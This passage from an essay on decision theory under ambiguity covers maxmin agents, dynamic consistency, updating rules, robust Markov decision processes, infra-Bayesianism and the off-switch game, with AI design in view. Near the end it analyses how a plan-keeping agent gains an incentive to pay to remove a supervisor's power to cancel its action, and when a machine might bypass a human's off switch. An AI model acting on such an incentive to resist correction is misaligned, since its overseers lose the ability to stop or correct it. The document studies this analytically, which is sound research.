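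The converse also holds. According to Epstein and Schneider (2003), the published version, maxmin agents are dynamically consistent if and only if their set of probabilities is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. This parallels the familiar result that agents who maximise expected utility under a single probability are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule. So the inconsistency in the two-urn case came from applying prior-by-prior updating to a set that was not rectangular.

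Such an agent also has no reason to refuse free information. After each piece of news, its best available option is worth at least as much as any option it might have fixed in advance. The recursion preserves this ranking as it works back to the start, so waiting for the news is worth at least as much as choosing now.

### What filling out the set costs

A designer can always replace a set of beliefs with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The new set keeps the same one-step chances and later conditional chances, but the agent now allows every combination of them.

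For the two urns, the chance of black in X and the chance of black in Y can now each be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other. The overall chance of black, which was exactly 1/2, therefore now ranges from 0 to 1 as well. For Ellsberg's urn, where the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow, the chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of black given "not yellow". Multiplying the two lowest values gives black a chance of 1/9, although the agent knows it is 1/3.

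| | Original set | Filled-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Two urns: chance of black | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Guaranteed by betting on black | 1 | −1 |
| Ellsberg's urn: chance of black | 1/3 | 1/9 to 1 |
| Guaranteed by bet III (black or yellow) | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Guaranteed by bet IV (red or yellow) | 20/3 | 0 |

The two-urn agent now declines the bet from the start. It won't pay to avoid hearing the name of the urn, because it would decline either way. But it has given up a bet worth 1 under every probability that fits the facts. With Ellsberg's urn, the agent reverses the usual choice and prefers bet III to bet IV. It still prefers bet I to bet II, so it obeys the sure-thing principle.

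How much the designer loses depends on what the agent could otherwise have done. An agent that must hear the name of the urn before it chooses, and can't commit to a plan, would have declined the bet with the original set too, so it loses nothing when the set is filled out. The loss arises with agents that could have bet before hearing the name or committed themselves to betting.

The reversal doesn't depend on extreme beliefs. Epstein and Schneider's theorem requires every member of the set to give each colour some chance, so they use an urn that holds between 15 and 45 balls of each unknown colour. Filling out that set spreads the known chance of 1/3 over a range from 1/5 to 5/9. Bet IV then guarantees 4.44, less than the 5 that bet III guarantees. Epstein and Schneider accept that the usual preference for bet IV is intuitive and conclude that, in some settings, "ambiguity may render dynamic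 consistency problematic."

In other settings the agent's set is already rectangular, so it doesn't need filling out. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at each step, where the chance of going up is somewhere between, say, 40% and 60%. The set is rectangular if nothing the agent knows ties the chance at one step to the chance at another. In the two-urn case and Ellsberg's urn, a known total does link the chances (ten black marbles in the first, sixty red and yellow balls in the second). A designer can therefore check whether the evidence contains such links. If it doesn't, the agent's plans will be consistent without any additions to its set.

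### Is it legitimate to choose beliefs this way?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a rectangular set suits only some kinds of news. Ellsberg's original set is rectangular if the agent will hear whether the ball is black, but not if it will hear whether the ball is yellow or whether it is red. They see nothing peculiar about hearing that a ball isn't yellow. They argue that a theory of rational choice should provide guidance for an agent that hears this, and that avoiding such cases only hides the problem.

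Filling out the set does give an answer for every kind of news, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on which news it expects. If the agent expects to hear whether the ball is black, it gives black a chance of 1/3. If it expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, it gives black any chance from 1/9 to 1. It has received no news about the urn in either case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and a schedule of announcements is not a fact about the colour of the balls.

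Epstein and Schneider defend their approach by distinguishing the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set it uses in the maxmin formula, which also reflects its reasoning about its own later choices. On this view, the two-urn agent knows that there are ten black marbles, but it declines the bet because a maxmin agent has to choose that way to agree with its later self. Epstein and Schneider admit they can't prove that everything such a set implies will seem intuitive.

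Bastianello, Faro and Santos defend the enlargement as a precaution in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2021). They treat the original set as a group of experts and add experts until the group is rectangular, which protects the agent from sure regret. In Bradley and Steele's committee, the new expert would agree with Mr White that X holds no black marbles and with Mrs Black that Y holds none.

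That expert holds an opinion that every original member knows to be wrong. The defence explains why an agent might want to listen anyway, but the bet is still lost. For an AI, the case for filling out the set is strongest when the designer cares more about predictable behaviour than about such gains. An agent with the filled-out set won't give anything up to avoid news it already expects, and anyone who knows its plan can predict what it will do.

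### Judging an agent by the news it expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict between ambiguity aversion and consistency rests on a mistake. A plan specifies what to do in each situation the planner foresees. Critics of ambiguity aversion test the agent's plans against a decision tree they drew themselves, such as one where the agent will hear either "yellow" or "not yellow". But if the agent foresees different situations, its plans were not made for the ones in that tree.

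Hill's example is an investor in a drug company, with the same probabilities as Ellsberg's urn. In the urn version, suppose the agent thinks it may hear "yellow", "not yellow", or nothing. If it hears "not yellow", it will prefer black to red. If it hears nothing, it will prefer bet IV to bet III. These later preferences disagree with each other, so the agent can prefer bet IV now without contradicting all of them.

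Hill gives figures for which the whole pattern is consistent. The agent has a two-thirds chance of hearing nothing, and its chance of hearing "yellow" is between 1/12 and 1/6. Working backwards, it finds that bet I guarantees 2.78 and bet II nothing, while bet III guarantees 3.89 and bet IV 5.28. It therefore makes Ellsberg's choices, I over II and IV over III, and is dynamically consistent on its own tree. Hill doesn't dwell on one drawback, which is that even this agent no longer has an exact figure for the chance of black, the one probability it knew. That chance now ranges from 28% to 47%.

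Hill proves that if a dynamically consistent agent foresees exactly the tree that the critic drew, its set must be rectangular. So a dynamically consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences doesn't expect to hear just "yellow" or "not yellow". Hill advises an analyst who finds a set that isn't rectangular to recheck the tree.

This is good advice for someone studying people, whose expectations are hard to observe. It helps less with an AI whose designers have told it exactly what it will learn. If such an AI's set of probabilities still isn't rectangular, its designers can't explain the inconsistency by saying it expected a different decision tree. The AI is inconsistent by Hill's standard as well as the older one, and its designers have to change either its beliefs or how it chooses.

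Hill also reconsiders the refusal of free information. Deciding to learn something may change an agent's beliefs even before the information arrives, because it changes what the agent expects to believe later. Hill compares this to buying insurance, where the buyer should use the chance of damage that will apply once the policy is in force. So the agent may have one set of probabilities if it refuses the information and another if it accepts. Hill proves that information has a value of at least zero in every decision if and only if the set for accepting is contained in the set for refusing.

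Hill concludes that a consistent maxmin agent refuses information only when the information has an opportunity cost, because accepting it means giving up other information the agent expected to get.

### A quick review in place of a full one

We can test this conclusion with the hospital system. Suppose a patient has one of three forms of an illness. The chance of form 1 is known to be 1/3, and the chance of form 2 is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2. Drug A works only on form 1 and drug B only on form 2. A successful treatment is worth 10, and the system can order just one drug. A full review by a pharmacist would tell the system which form the patient has, while a quick review would tell it only whether the patient has form 3. Neither review lets the pharmacist cancel the order.

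With no review, the system orders drug A, which guarantees 3.33. With the full review, it can treat forms 1 and 2 correctly, which guarantees 10 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 5. Suppose the system fills out its set as Epstein and Schneider propose. With the quick review, the chance of hearing "not form 3" may then be as low as 1/2, and the chance that drug A works given that news may be as low as 2/5, so the quick review is worth 10 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 2.

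The last column of the table is for an expected-utility maximiser that thinks the three forms equally likely.

| If the system refuses the quick review | Maxmin: refuse or accept | Expected utility: refuse or accept |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the full review, and would get it anyway | 5 or 5 | 6.67 or 6.67 |
| It gets the full review, which the quick one would replace | 5 or 2 | 6.67 or 3.33 |
| It gets no review | 3.33 or 2 | 3.33 or 3.33 |

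Both agents refuse the quick review when it would replace the full one, which fits Hill's explanation. Someone who saw the system refuse a quick review might suspect that it was averse to information, when it only preferred the full one. To tell the difference, they would need to know what else the system expected to learn.

But the maxmin system also refuses the quick review when there is no other review to lose. Hill's theorem predicts this, because accepting widens the system's set. Displaced information doesn't explain the refusal, though. By accepting, the system loses the use of information it already had, the 1/3 chance of form 1.

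Hill doesn't require an agent to fill out its set, and observes that some way of revising beliefs always gives the information a value of at least zero. The chance of form 1 is the chance of "not form 3" multiplied by the chance of form 1 given "not form 3". A rectangular set lets these two numbers vary separately, so their product can stay at 1/3 only if neither varies. The system can therefore satisfy Hill's condition here only by settling on a single probability as soon as it agrees to the review, although agreeing tells it nothing about the patient. The two-urn agent is in the same position, since accepting the name of the urn widens its set although no other information was on offer.

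The system refuses in the last row because it uses its original set if it refuses and the filled-out set if it accepts. If it used the filled-out set in both cases, drug A without a review would also guarantee only 2, and it would have no reason to refuse. A designer who relies on rectangular sets should therefore settle on the set before the system can influence what it will learn, because otherwise filling out the set can itself produce refusals.

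### Rectangular uncertainty in machine planning

Researchers who build planning systems arrived at the same condition in a different way. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that, in each state, picks an action, gets a reward r, and moves to a next state with known probabilities. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward. Grand-Clément (2026) brings together the main results in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

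The usual method assumes that the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action. The value V(s) of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of ( min over p of [ r + γ p·V ] ),

where a is an action, p is any plausible list of chances for the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and p·V is the average value of the next state under p. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the formula repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. This is Epstein and Schneider's recursion with a choice of action added.

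The recursion also works under a weaker assumption, which lets the chances for different actions in the same state depend on each other but allows no links between states. The best policy may then need to randomise between actions. Grand-Clément shows that the recursion gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors if and only if the set, after adding all mixtures of its members, is rectangular in this weaker sense.

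Without that structure, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently. Grand-Clément's proof uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller moves at random along the roads and earns 1 at each visit to the home town. The set contains every way of assigning chances to the roads so that the chances on the roads out of each town add up to 1, as do the chances on the roads into it. The worst case keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible. It brings the total discounted reward down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when some route visits every town once and returns home. Deciding whether a map has such a route is known to be NP-hard, so finding the worst case is NP-hard too.

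*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a result of this kind to a 2013 theorem by Wiesemann and colleagues. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result doesn't apply when the set contains everything within a certain distance of a best estimate, for a common family of distance measures. It also gives the first algorithms for evaluating policies in that case. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that even with rectangular chances, finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard if the costs are uncertain too and the agent's evidence links the cost in one state to the cost in another.

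So designers have a practical reason to assume rectangular uncertainty, whether or not it matches what the system knows.

### When the unknown is a fixed fact

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows what can be lost by making the assumption. An agent repeatedly returns to a starting state, where it has two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state with no reward. The agent doesn't know which action is better, but it is the same one every time.

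A sensible agent chooses its first action by tossing a coin, sees where that action leads, and picks the right action from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected total of 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew the right action from the start. The table compares the sensible agent with agents that treat the same unknown as if it could change.

| What the agent assumes | Best guaranteed total |
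|---|---|
| The right action is unknown but fixed | 4.29 |
| The right action may change at every visit | 2.37 |
| Each action has its own separate worst case | 0 |

If the right action may change at every visit, past results don't help the agent choose, and it can do no better than toss a coin each time. If each action has its own worst case, both may lead to the bad state, and the agent expects to gain nothing. This repeats the mistake of the filled-out two-urn set, in which both urns could contain no black marbles. Grand-Clément shows that when an opponent sets the chances afresh after seeing each action, the agent's worst case is the same as if its set had been filled out to be rectangular.

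The agent that assumes separate worst cases has no reason to avoid information, but no reason to seek it either. Suppose the hospital system plans this way and doesn't know which of two drugs works against a new infection. A hundred recoveries on one drug won't raise that drug's guaranteed value for the next patient. The system would accept a free test that identified the better drug, but it wouldn't pay for one, because it would plan as if the answer might be different tomorrow. People who saw it ignore the evidence could easily mistake this for an aversion to information.

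One remedy is to treat the whole history as part of the state, so that the plausible chances can narrow as results come in. Epstein and Schneider's theory allows this because it lets the one-step chances depend on the past in any way. In the example with two actions, this remedy restores the full 4.29, because a single try settles the question. When a result settles the question only partly, as learning that the ball is not yellow does with Ellsberg's urn, a rectangular set may again have to include combinations the agent knows are impossible.

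The remedy also takes a lot of computation. A planner that tracked ten states over twenty steps would have to consider up to 10²⁰ sequences of states. Restricting the set to a few fixed possibilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy that can learn from its history is NP-hard in general, even with only two possible models of the world.

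## Keeping to the plan after the evidence arrives

Filling out a set of probabilities keeps a maxmin agent's plans consistent, but it can make the agent refuse bets that all its original probabilities favoured. A designer who wants the agent to take those bets can leave the set unchanged and change what the agent does after it learns something. In the two-urn example, the designer wants the agent to still bet on black after it hears which urn the coin picked, even though the bet could then be worth as little as −1.

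### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed the most direct remedy. A resolute agent works out its best plan at the start and then carries it out because it was the best plan, even if it would choose differently when considering only what can still happen. At the two urns, a resolute agent bets no matter which urn it hears, because that plan guarantees 1 and is the best available at the start.

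Mark Machina also wanted agents to keep their plans, but he changed their later preferences instead. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe the version of his rule that he and David Schmeidler gave for unknown probabilities. To compare two options after some evidence, the agent combines each option with the payoffs its plan would have brought if the evidence had been false. It then applies its original ranking of whole plans. After "X", the two-urn agent compares betting on both urns, which guarantees 1, with declining on X and betting on Y. The second plan is worth ½ × (3 − 4q), which could be as low as −½, so the agent prefers to bet. Machina's agent therefore does what it now wants, while McClennen's may have to act against its present preference.

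Neither agent has a reason to refuse free information. Ye argues more generally in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that an agent that is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand does at least as well, by its own ranking, with the more informative of two free sources as with the other.

Having some evidence allows more plans than having none, but it is less obvious that a weather forecast with 90% reliability allows more than one with 80%, since both predict either rain or no rain. Ye's argument is that anyone with the better forecast can imitate the worse one by adding noise. Suppose they take an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the better forecast is for rain, and with probability 1/8 when it isn't. On a rainy day, their chance of having the umbrella is

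0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8,

the same as if they had followed the worse forecast. Noise can't turn the worse forecast into the better one. Ye proves that one source is more informative than another in this sense, which is Blackwell's, exactly when it makes available every plan that the other does in every decision, and further plans in some.

As before, a wider choice of plans can't hurt an agent whose ranking stays fixed. For rules that only sort options into permitted and forbidden, Ye also needs the condition that an option the rule permits stays permitted when other options are removed. Most rules in the literature meet this condition, but minimax regret doesn't, because removing one option can change the regret of the others.

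A resolute agent can benefit from information even if it doesn't update its beliefs well. Ye uses a four-position version of the unmarked clock, where the evidence always favours the wrong bet. A correct bet gains 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. If the agent reads the clock correctly 80% of the time, betting with the evidence loses 0.4 on average, and betting against it gains 0.2. A resolute agent can plan to bet against the evidence, so it benefits from looking at the clock, while an ordinary Bayesian would do better not to look. The same goes for an AI that doubts its own ability to condition correctly, which was Neth's worry.

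But the agent must be certain that it will stick to the plan. If the two-urn agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will reconsider and decline, whichever urn is named, then hearing the name is worth 0.9 to it instead of 1. It will give up as much as 0.1 to stay uninformed.

Ye takes no side on whether rational agents should be resolute. Critics object that resolute agents sometimes have to choose what they don't prefer, and that an earlier plan has no authority over a later choice. Defenders reply that sophisticated agents can end up with less than they could have had for certain. Lara Buchak suggests that the dispute depends on whether an agent is a series of momentary selves or one thing that lasts through time. An AI's designers can leave that question open, since they may be able to build a system that doesn't deliberate again after the evidence arrives. They have more reason to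 ask whether they would want such a system.

### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff want the agent's updated beliefs to support the plan, so that it has no need to override its own judgment. Their method keeps the maxmin rule and discards some of the probabilities. The version that discards the fewest works as follows:

1. Find the probabilities under which the planned option is at least as good, given the evidence, as every alternative that would have paid the same had the evidence been false.
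2. Find the lowest value that any of these supporting probabilities gives the planned option after the evidence.
3. Keep every probability in the original set that gives the planned option at least that value, and condition it on the evidence.

When the two-urn agent hears "X", the planned bet is worth 4q − 1 and declining is worth 0. The bet is at least as good as declining if q is ¼ or more, so the agent keeps the probabilities that give black a chance of at least ¼. The lowest value of the bet is now 0, which is no worse than declining, so the agent can carry out its plan. After "Y" it again keeps the probabilities that give black a chance of at least ¼, which are now those with q no higher than ¾.

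The two options tie, so the agent is only just willing to bet. It could break the tie by discarding more probabilities. If it kept only those that give black at least ½, the bet would guarantee 1. But in some other decisions every version of the method produces a tie. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no updating rule of this kind can always preserve a strict preference for the plan. A designer would therefore also need to make the AI break ties in favour of its plan.

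Hanany and Klibanoff use a version of Ellsberg's urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and between 30 and 50 are red. After "not yellow", prior-by-prior updating gives black a chance between 4/9 and 4/7. An agent that planned to pick black keeps only the values of ½ or more, and an agent that planned to pick red keeps only those of ½ or less. Both keep ½ itself, so a belief in even chances would satisfy both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red. It doesn't change either plan, but at even chances it would now beat both colours. No single belief can then satisfy both plans, because the first requires black's chance to be at least 19/36 and the second requires it to be at most 17/36.

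So the updated beliefs have to depend on which options the agent had. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this unacceptable because they think only facts should change beliefs. They complain that agents in such theories can "deform their beliefs at will". Suppose two AI systems at the urns have the same evidence, but one planned to bet on black and the other planned the equivalent bet on white. After "X", the first believes the chance of black is at least ¼, and the second believes it is at most ¾. Each system's answer to a question about the urn therefore depends on what it was planning to do.

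Hanany and Klibanoff reply that Bayes' rule is itself justified mainly by keeping an expected-utility maximiser's plans consistent. A maxmin agent that wants to keep its plans has to let its available options affect how it updates, because no updating rule that ignores them can keep every maxmin agent's plans consistent. The dependence is limited, since the agent can ignore options that are clearly worse than others, and when its set of probabilities is already rectangular, the method that discards the fewest probabilities discards none.

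The reply works if the updated set is used only to choose actions, but it is less convincing if people also rely on the set as a record of what the AI has learned. A designer could have the AI keep a full set for answering questions and a reduced one for acting, but its overseers would have to know which one they were reading.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the method beyond maxmin to other rules, including the smooth model and minimax regret. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for the maxmin case that they describe as easy to implement.

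### Dropping or reweighting probabilities

Other updating rules, such as maximum likelihood updating, discard probabilities because of the evidence, without looking at the plan. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise between that rule and prior-by-prior updating. The agent keeps a probability p after evidence E if

p(E) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any member of the set gives E),

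where ρ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating.

In Kovach's example, an investor consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay the same or shrink. News of rising unemployment then rules out growth. The experts had put the chance of this news at 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. Prior-by-prior updating keeps all three experts, including the first, whose forecast was much worse than the others. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the third, although the second did almost as well. With a threshold of ½, the investor drops the first expert and keeps the other two.

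This is a sensible way to learn whom to trust, but it does nothing for the two-urn agent. Its probabilities all give "X" the same chance, so they all pass the test, black still dilates and the agent still declines. (Maximum likelihood updating does keep a known chance exact for an event that can happen only if the evidence is true. Black can come up with either urn.)

With Ellsberg's urn, the agent can drop some probabilities but still can't keep both of its plans. The chance of "not yellow" is 1/3 + λ, where λ is the chance of red, and is at most 1. With a threshold ρ of at least 1/3, the agent keeps the probabilities for which λ is at least ρ − 1/3. After the announcement, the lowest chance of black is 1/3 and the lowest chance of red is 1 − 1/(3ρ). If ρ is below ½, the agent therefore picks black, which breaks its plan to choose bet IV over bet III. If ρ is above ½, it picks red, which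 breaks its plan to choose bet I over bet II.

Kovach shows that dropping probabilities can also make the agent's final beliefs depend on the order of the evidence, because the agent may drop a probability early that later evidence would have supported. Only a threshold of 0 is sure to avoid this.

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, finds that such an agent can also lose its caution too quickly. Each of two urns holds a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that is one or the other. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the first urn, and nobody knows how it was decided in the second. A maxmin agent values a bet that pays 1 if black is drawn at 1/2 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second. It then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and put back. With a threshold of 4/5, it now values the bet at 5/9 for the first urn and 7/12 for the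 second. It has come to prefer the ambiguous urn after the same single observation from each, which an AI designed to be careful with thin data should not do.

In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) reweight probabilities to meet a condition they summarise as "not all news can be bad news". If a bet would be worth at most c after every possible result, it must be worth at most c now. The two-urn agent violates this condition because its bet is worth 1 now and −1 after either name.

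Their rule treats the agent's information as lumps of probability, each covering a group of possibilities. In Ellsberg's urn, black has a lump of 1/3, and red and yellow share a lump of 2/3. Before the agent hears some news, it divides each lump among the possible results according to how many of the lump's possibilities fall under each. It then updates on the news by Bayes' rule. If the news is whether the ball is yellow, the shared lump splits evenly, so red and yellow get 1/3 each. After hearing "not yellow", the agent therefore gives black and red equal chances.

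In one of their examples, the proxy rule prevents dilation. A fair draw selects one of two urns with 12 balls each. Urn I has at least 4 red and at least 2 green balls, and urn II has at least 4 green and at least 2 red. The agent sees a ball from the selected urn and holds a bet that pays 1 if the urn is I. The bet is worth ½ beforehand. Under prior-by-prior updating, it falls to 1/3 if the ball is red and to 1/6 if it is green, so it loses value whichever colour the agent sees. Under the proxy rule, the agent splits the six unknown balls in each urn evenly between the colours, so the bet is worth 7/12 after red and 5/12 after green. Maximum likelihood updating fails the same condition in a similar example, where a bet worth ½ falls to 2/5 after either colour.

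The proxy rule also works better with a long series of unreliable signals. Suppose the chance of a positive signal is either 1/3 or 2/3, but the agent thinks there is some small probability that the signals are arbitrary. Under prior-by-prior updating, the agent's range of probabilities for each hypothesis eventually widens to span 0 to 1, however clear the pattern. Under the Dempster–Shafer rule, which here amounts to maximum likelihood updating, the agent ends up with the beliefs it started with. Under the proxy rule, it learns which hypothesis is right unless the share of positive signals settles between about 42% and 58%.

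But the rule doesn't apply to the two urns in Bradley and Steele's example, because the agent can't express everything it knows about them as lumps. If it puts a lump of ½ on each urn, it leaves out the fact that black also has a chance of ½. Where the rule does apply, the agent may still dislike news. Without the announcement, bet IV on red or yellow is worth 6.67. If the announcement is coming, the bet will be worth 10 after "yellow" and 5 after "not yellow". Its value now is 5, because the chance of yellow may be zero. The agent will therefore pay up to 1.67 not to hear the announcement. It doesn't reverse its plans, because it values everything by working backwards, and for the same reason it gains nothing from being able to commit. Li's agent was in the same position.

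| Updating rule | Two urns, after "X" | Ellsberg's urn, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | Chance of black 0 to 1; declines | Picks black, whatever it planned |
| Maximum likelihood | Chance of black 0 to 1; declines | Picks red, whatever it planned |
| Partial Bayesian | Chance of black 0 to 1; declines | Picks black if ρ is below ½, red if above |
| Proxy | Does not apply | Indifferent, but may pay to avoid the news |
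| Plan-dependent | Chance of black ¼ to 1; willing to bet | Willing to pick whichever it planned |

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of this kind for AI, which they presented in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa. An AI is part of the world it has to predict, and that world contains other agents at least as complex as the AI, so none of its hypotheses can describe everything exactly. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis describe only some property of the world, for example that every second digit in a sequence is 0, and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

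Kosoy and Appel then need a way to update the set that keeps the agent's plans consistent. Suppose one probability distribution in the set gave the evidence a 50% chance and another gave it 1%. Conditioning each separately would scale both back up to a total of 1, which would discard the fact that the first gave the evidence fifty times the probability. Kosoy and Appel keep that information by leaving out the scaling. They also keep a record of how well the agent would have done if the evidence had been different.

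For each probability p in the set, a plan g and evidence E, the update goes as follows:

1. Delete every outcome that E rules out and leave the weights of the others as they are. The result is a measure m, whose total weight is p(E).
2. Work out how much the deleted outcomes would have added to expected utility under the plan. This is the constant b, equal to the sum of p(s) × u(g(s)) over the outcomes s that E rules out.
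3. Replace p with the pair (m, b).

The value of an option f after the evidence is then

min over (m, b) of ( sum over s in E of m(s) × u(f(s)) + b ).

A final rescaling brings the numbers back to a standard range without changing the order of the options.

The plan stays optimal. For each p, the expression in brackets is the expected utility under p of the complete plan "f if E happens, and g otherwise", so its minimum is the value the agent gave that plan at the start. If some f now scored higher than the planned option, putting f into the plan would have made it better from the start, so the original plan wouldn't have been the best one.

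In the two-urn case, the plan is to bet whichever urn the agent hears. When it hears "X", each value of q leaves a measure with a weight of q/2 on black and (1 − q)/2 on white. The constant is the half of the plan that depended on Y, which is ½ × (3 − 4q). (The theory first rescales utility so that constants are never negative. The table keeps the original payoffs, which doesn't affect the choice.)

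| Share of black in X | Constant b | Bet: measure + constant | Decline: measure + constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 3/2 | −1/2 + 3/2 = 1 | 0 + 3/2 = 3/2 |
| q = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| q = 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 |
| Lowest over all q | | 1 | −1/2 |

The agent bets because it still counts both halves of the hedge after hearing the name. If X holds no black marbles, the bet on X is a bad one, but the bet on Y would have been a very good one, and the constant accounts for this. Dividing each measure by its total weight shows that the chance of black given "X" still ranges from 0 to 1, but this dilation no longer affects the choice.

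This is Machina and Schmeidler's ranking in a different form. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if an updating method leaves a maxmin agent with an ordinary set of probabilities, it can't always reproduce that ranking, even among the options the agent actually had. Infra-Bayesian updating can, because it also stores constants. But an updated hypothesis then contains payoffs and depends on the plan, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint applies to the constants. It doesn't apply to the measures, which still show what the agent has learned about the urn. This is an advantage over discarding probabilities if people need to inspect an AI's beliefs.

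The agent must start from the best plan. Suppose it had planned to decline whichever urn it heard. The constant would then be 0 for every q. After "X", betting would score as low as −½ and declining would score 0, so it would decline. Planning to decline in one case makes declining look right in the other, so an AI that considered its options one at a time could settle on the worse plan and never find a reason to leave it. To avoid this, it must compare whole policies in advance, which takes a lot of computation for a long task.

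An infra-Bayesian agent need not be as pessimistic as this example suggests. It can hold several hypotheses and give each an ordinary probability, so that it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. If the agent's actions make no difference under one hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score and so doesn't affect the choice.

Work on the theory continued in 2025, with the paper *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* in April and an introduction to sets of probabilities and learnability in August. The notation in Kosoy and Appel's original post is out of date, so the post now links newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

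### When the plan meets a correction

A system that keeps its plan for any of these reasons is easier for people to predict. If the hospital system will follow a complete policy, the pharmacists can read it in advance and know what the system will do after each test result. The system also has no reason to avoid the test. But it may accept being overruled less readily than a system that abandons its plans.

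Suppose a supervisor can cancel the two-urn agent's bet after it hears "X", but not after it hears "Y". A sophisticated maxmin agent that updates prior by prior expects to decline anyway, so it loses nothing from the supervisor's power. An infra-Bayesian agent expects to bet whichever name it hears. If the supervisor is sure to cancel the bet on X, the bet on Y is only half of the hedge and could be worth as little as −½. The agent's best remaining plan is to decline after either name, so the guaranteed value of its plan falls from 1 to 0. Before hearing the name, it would give up as much as 1 to remove the supervisor's power. The agent has this incentive to resist correction because of the repair that made information harmless.

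Designers can deal with this by putting the correction into the plan, since "cancel the order" is one of the messages the system might receive. If the hospital system's policy is to order the drug unless a pharmacist cancels, a resolute system will accept the cancellation for the same reason it keeps to the rest of the policy, even if it would rather go ahead at that moment. But if its policy is to order the drug regardless, it will keep ordering after the pharmacists have found a good reason to stop. The policy may also not cover a message that nobody foresaw, such as news that the designers got the payoffs wrong. In that case, being resolute doesn't settle what the system should do.

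It also matters who chose the provision. A system that picks its own policy will include obedience only if obeying looks best by its original probabilities and payoffs, perhaps because pharmacists tend to cancel orders that would do harm. If the designers impose the provision, the pharmacist's message takes away an option the system would otherwise have had, so it is no longer free information and Ye's result doesn't cover it. A system could therefore prefer to receive every test result but not the pharmacist's message.

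## Deferring to a human in the off-switch game

When a pharmacist cancels an order, the system loses an option, but it may also learn that the order was a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models how this chance to learn gives a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. Neth doubts that the reason holds for a machine with a set of probabilities, since such a machine may refuse information. We can check this by working through the game with the maxmin rule.

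### Acting, switching off or deferring

The machine has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U and the machine doesn't, but the machine's only aim is to get the human as much utility as possible. (A machine with a goal of its own is a different case.) It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
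- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it, for U, or switch the machine off, for 0.

Suppose first that the human is rational, and so allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the machine off. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is higher. For a machine that maximises expected utility, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max( E[U], 0 ).

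So deferring is at least as good as the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, later illustrated it with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% chance of avoiding a booking worth −20 on average.

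Confidence shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The result depends on Alice's decision being correlated with U. If the off switch were equally likely to be pressed whatever U was, the value of deferring would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the better of the two. The result also depends on Rob being uncertain about U. A machine that is certain of U has nothing to learn from Alice, and if it thinks she might choose wrongly, it does better not to ask her.

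Designers can't avoid this problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines that were more uncertain than their evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Why a maxmin machine has no reason to bypass a rational human

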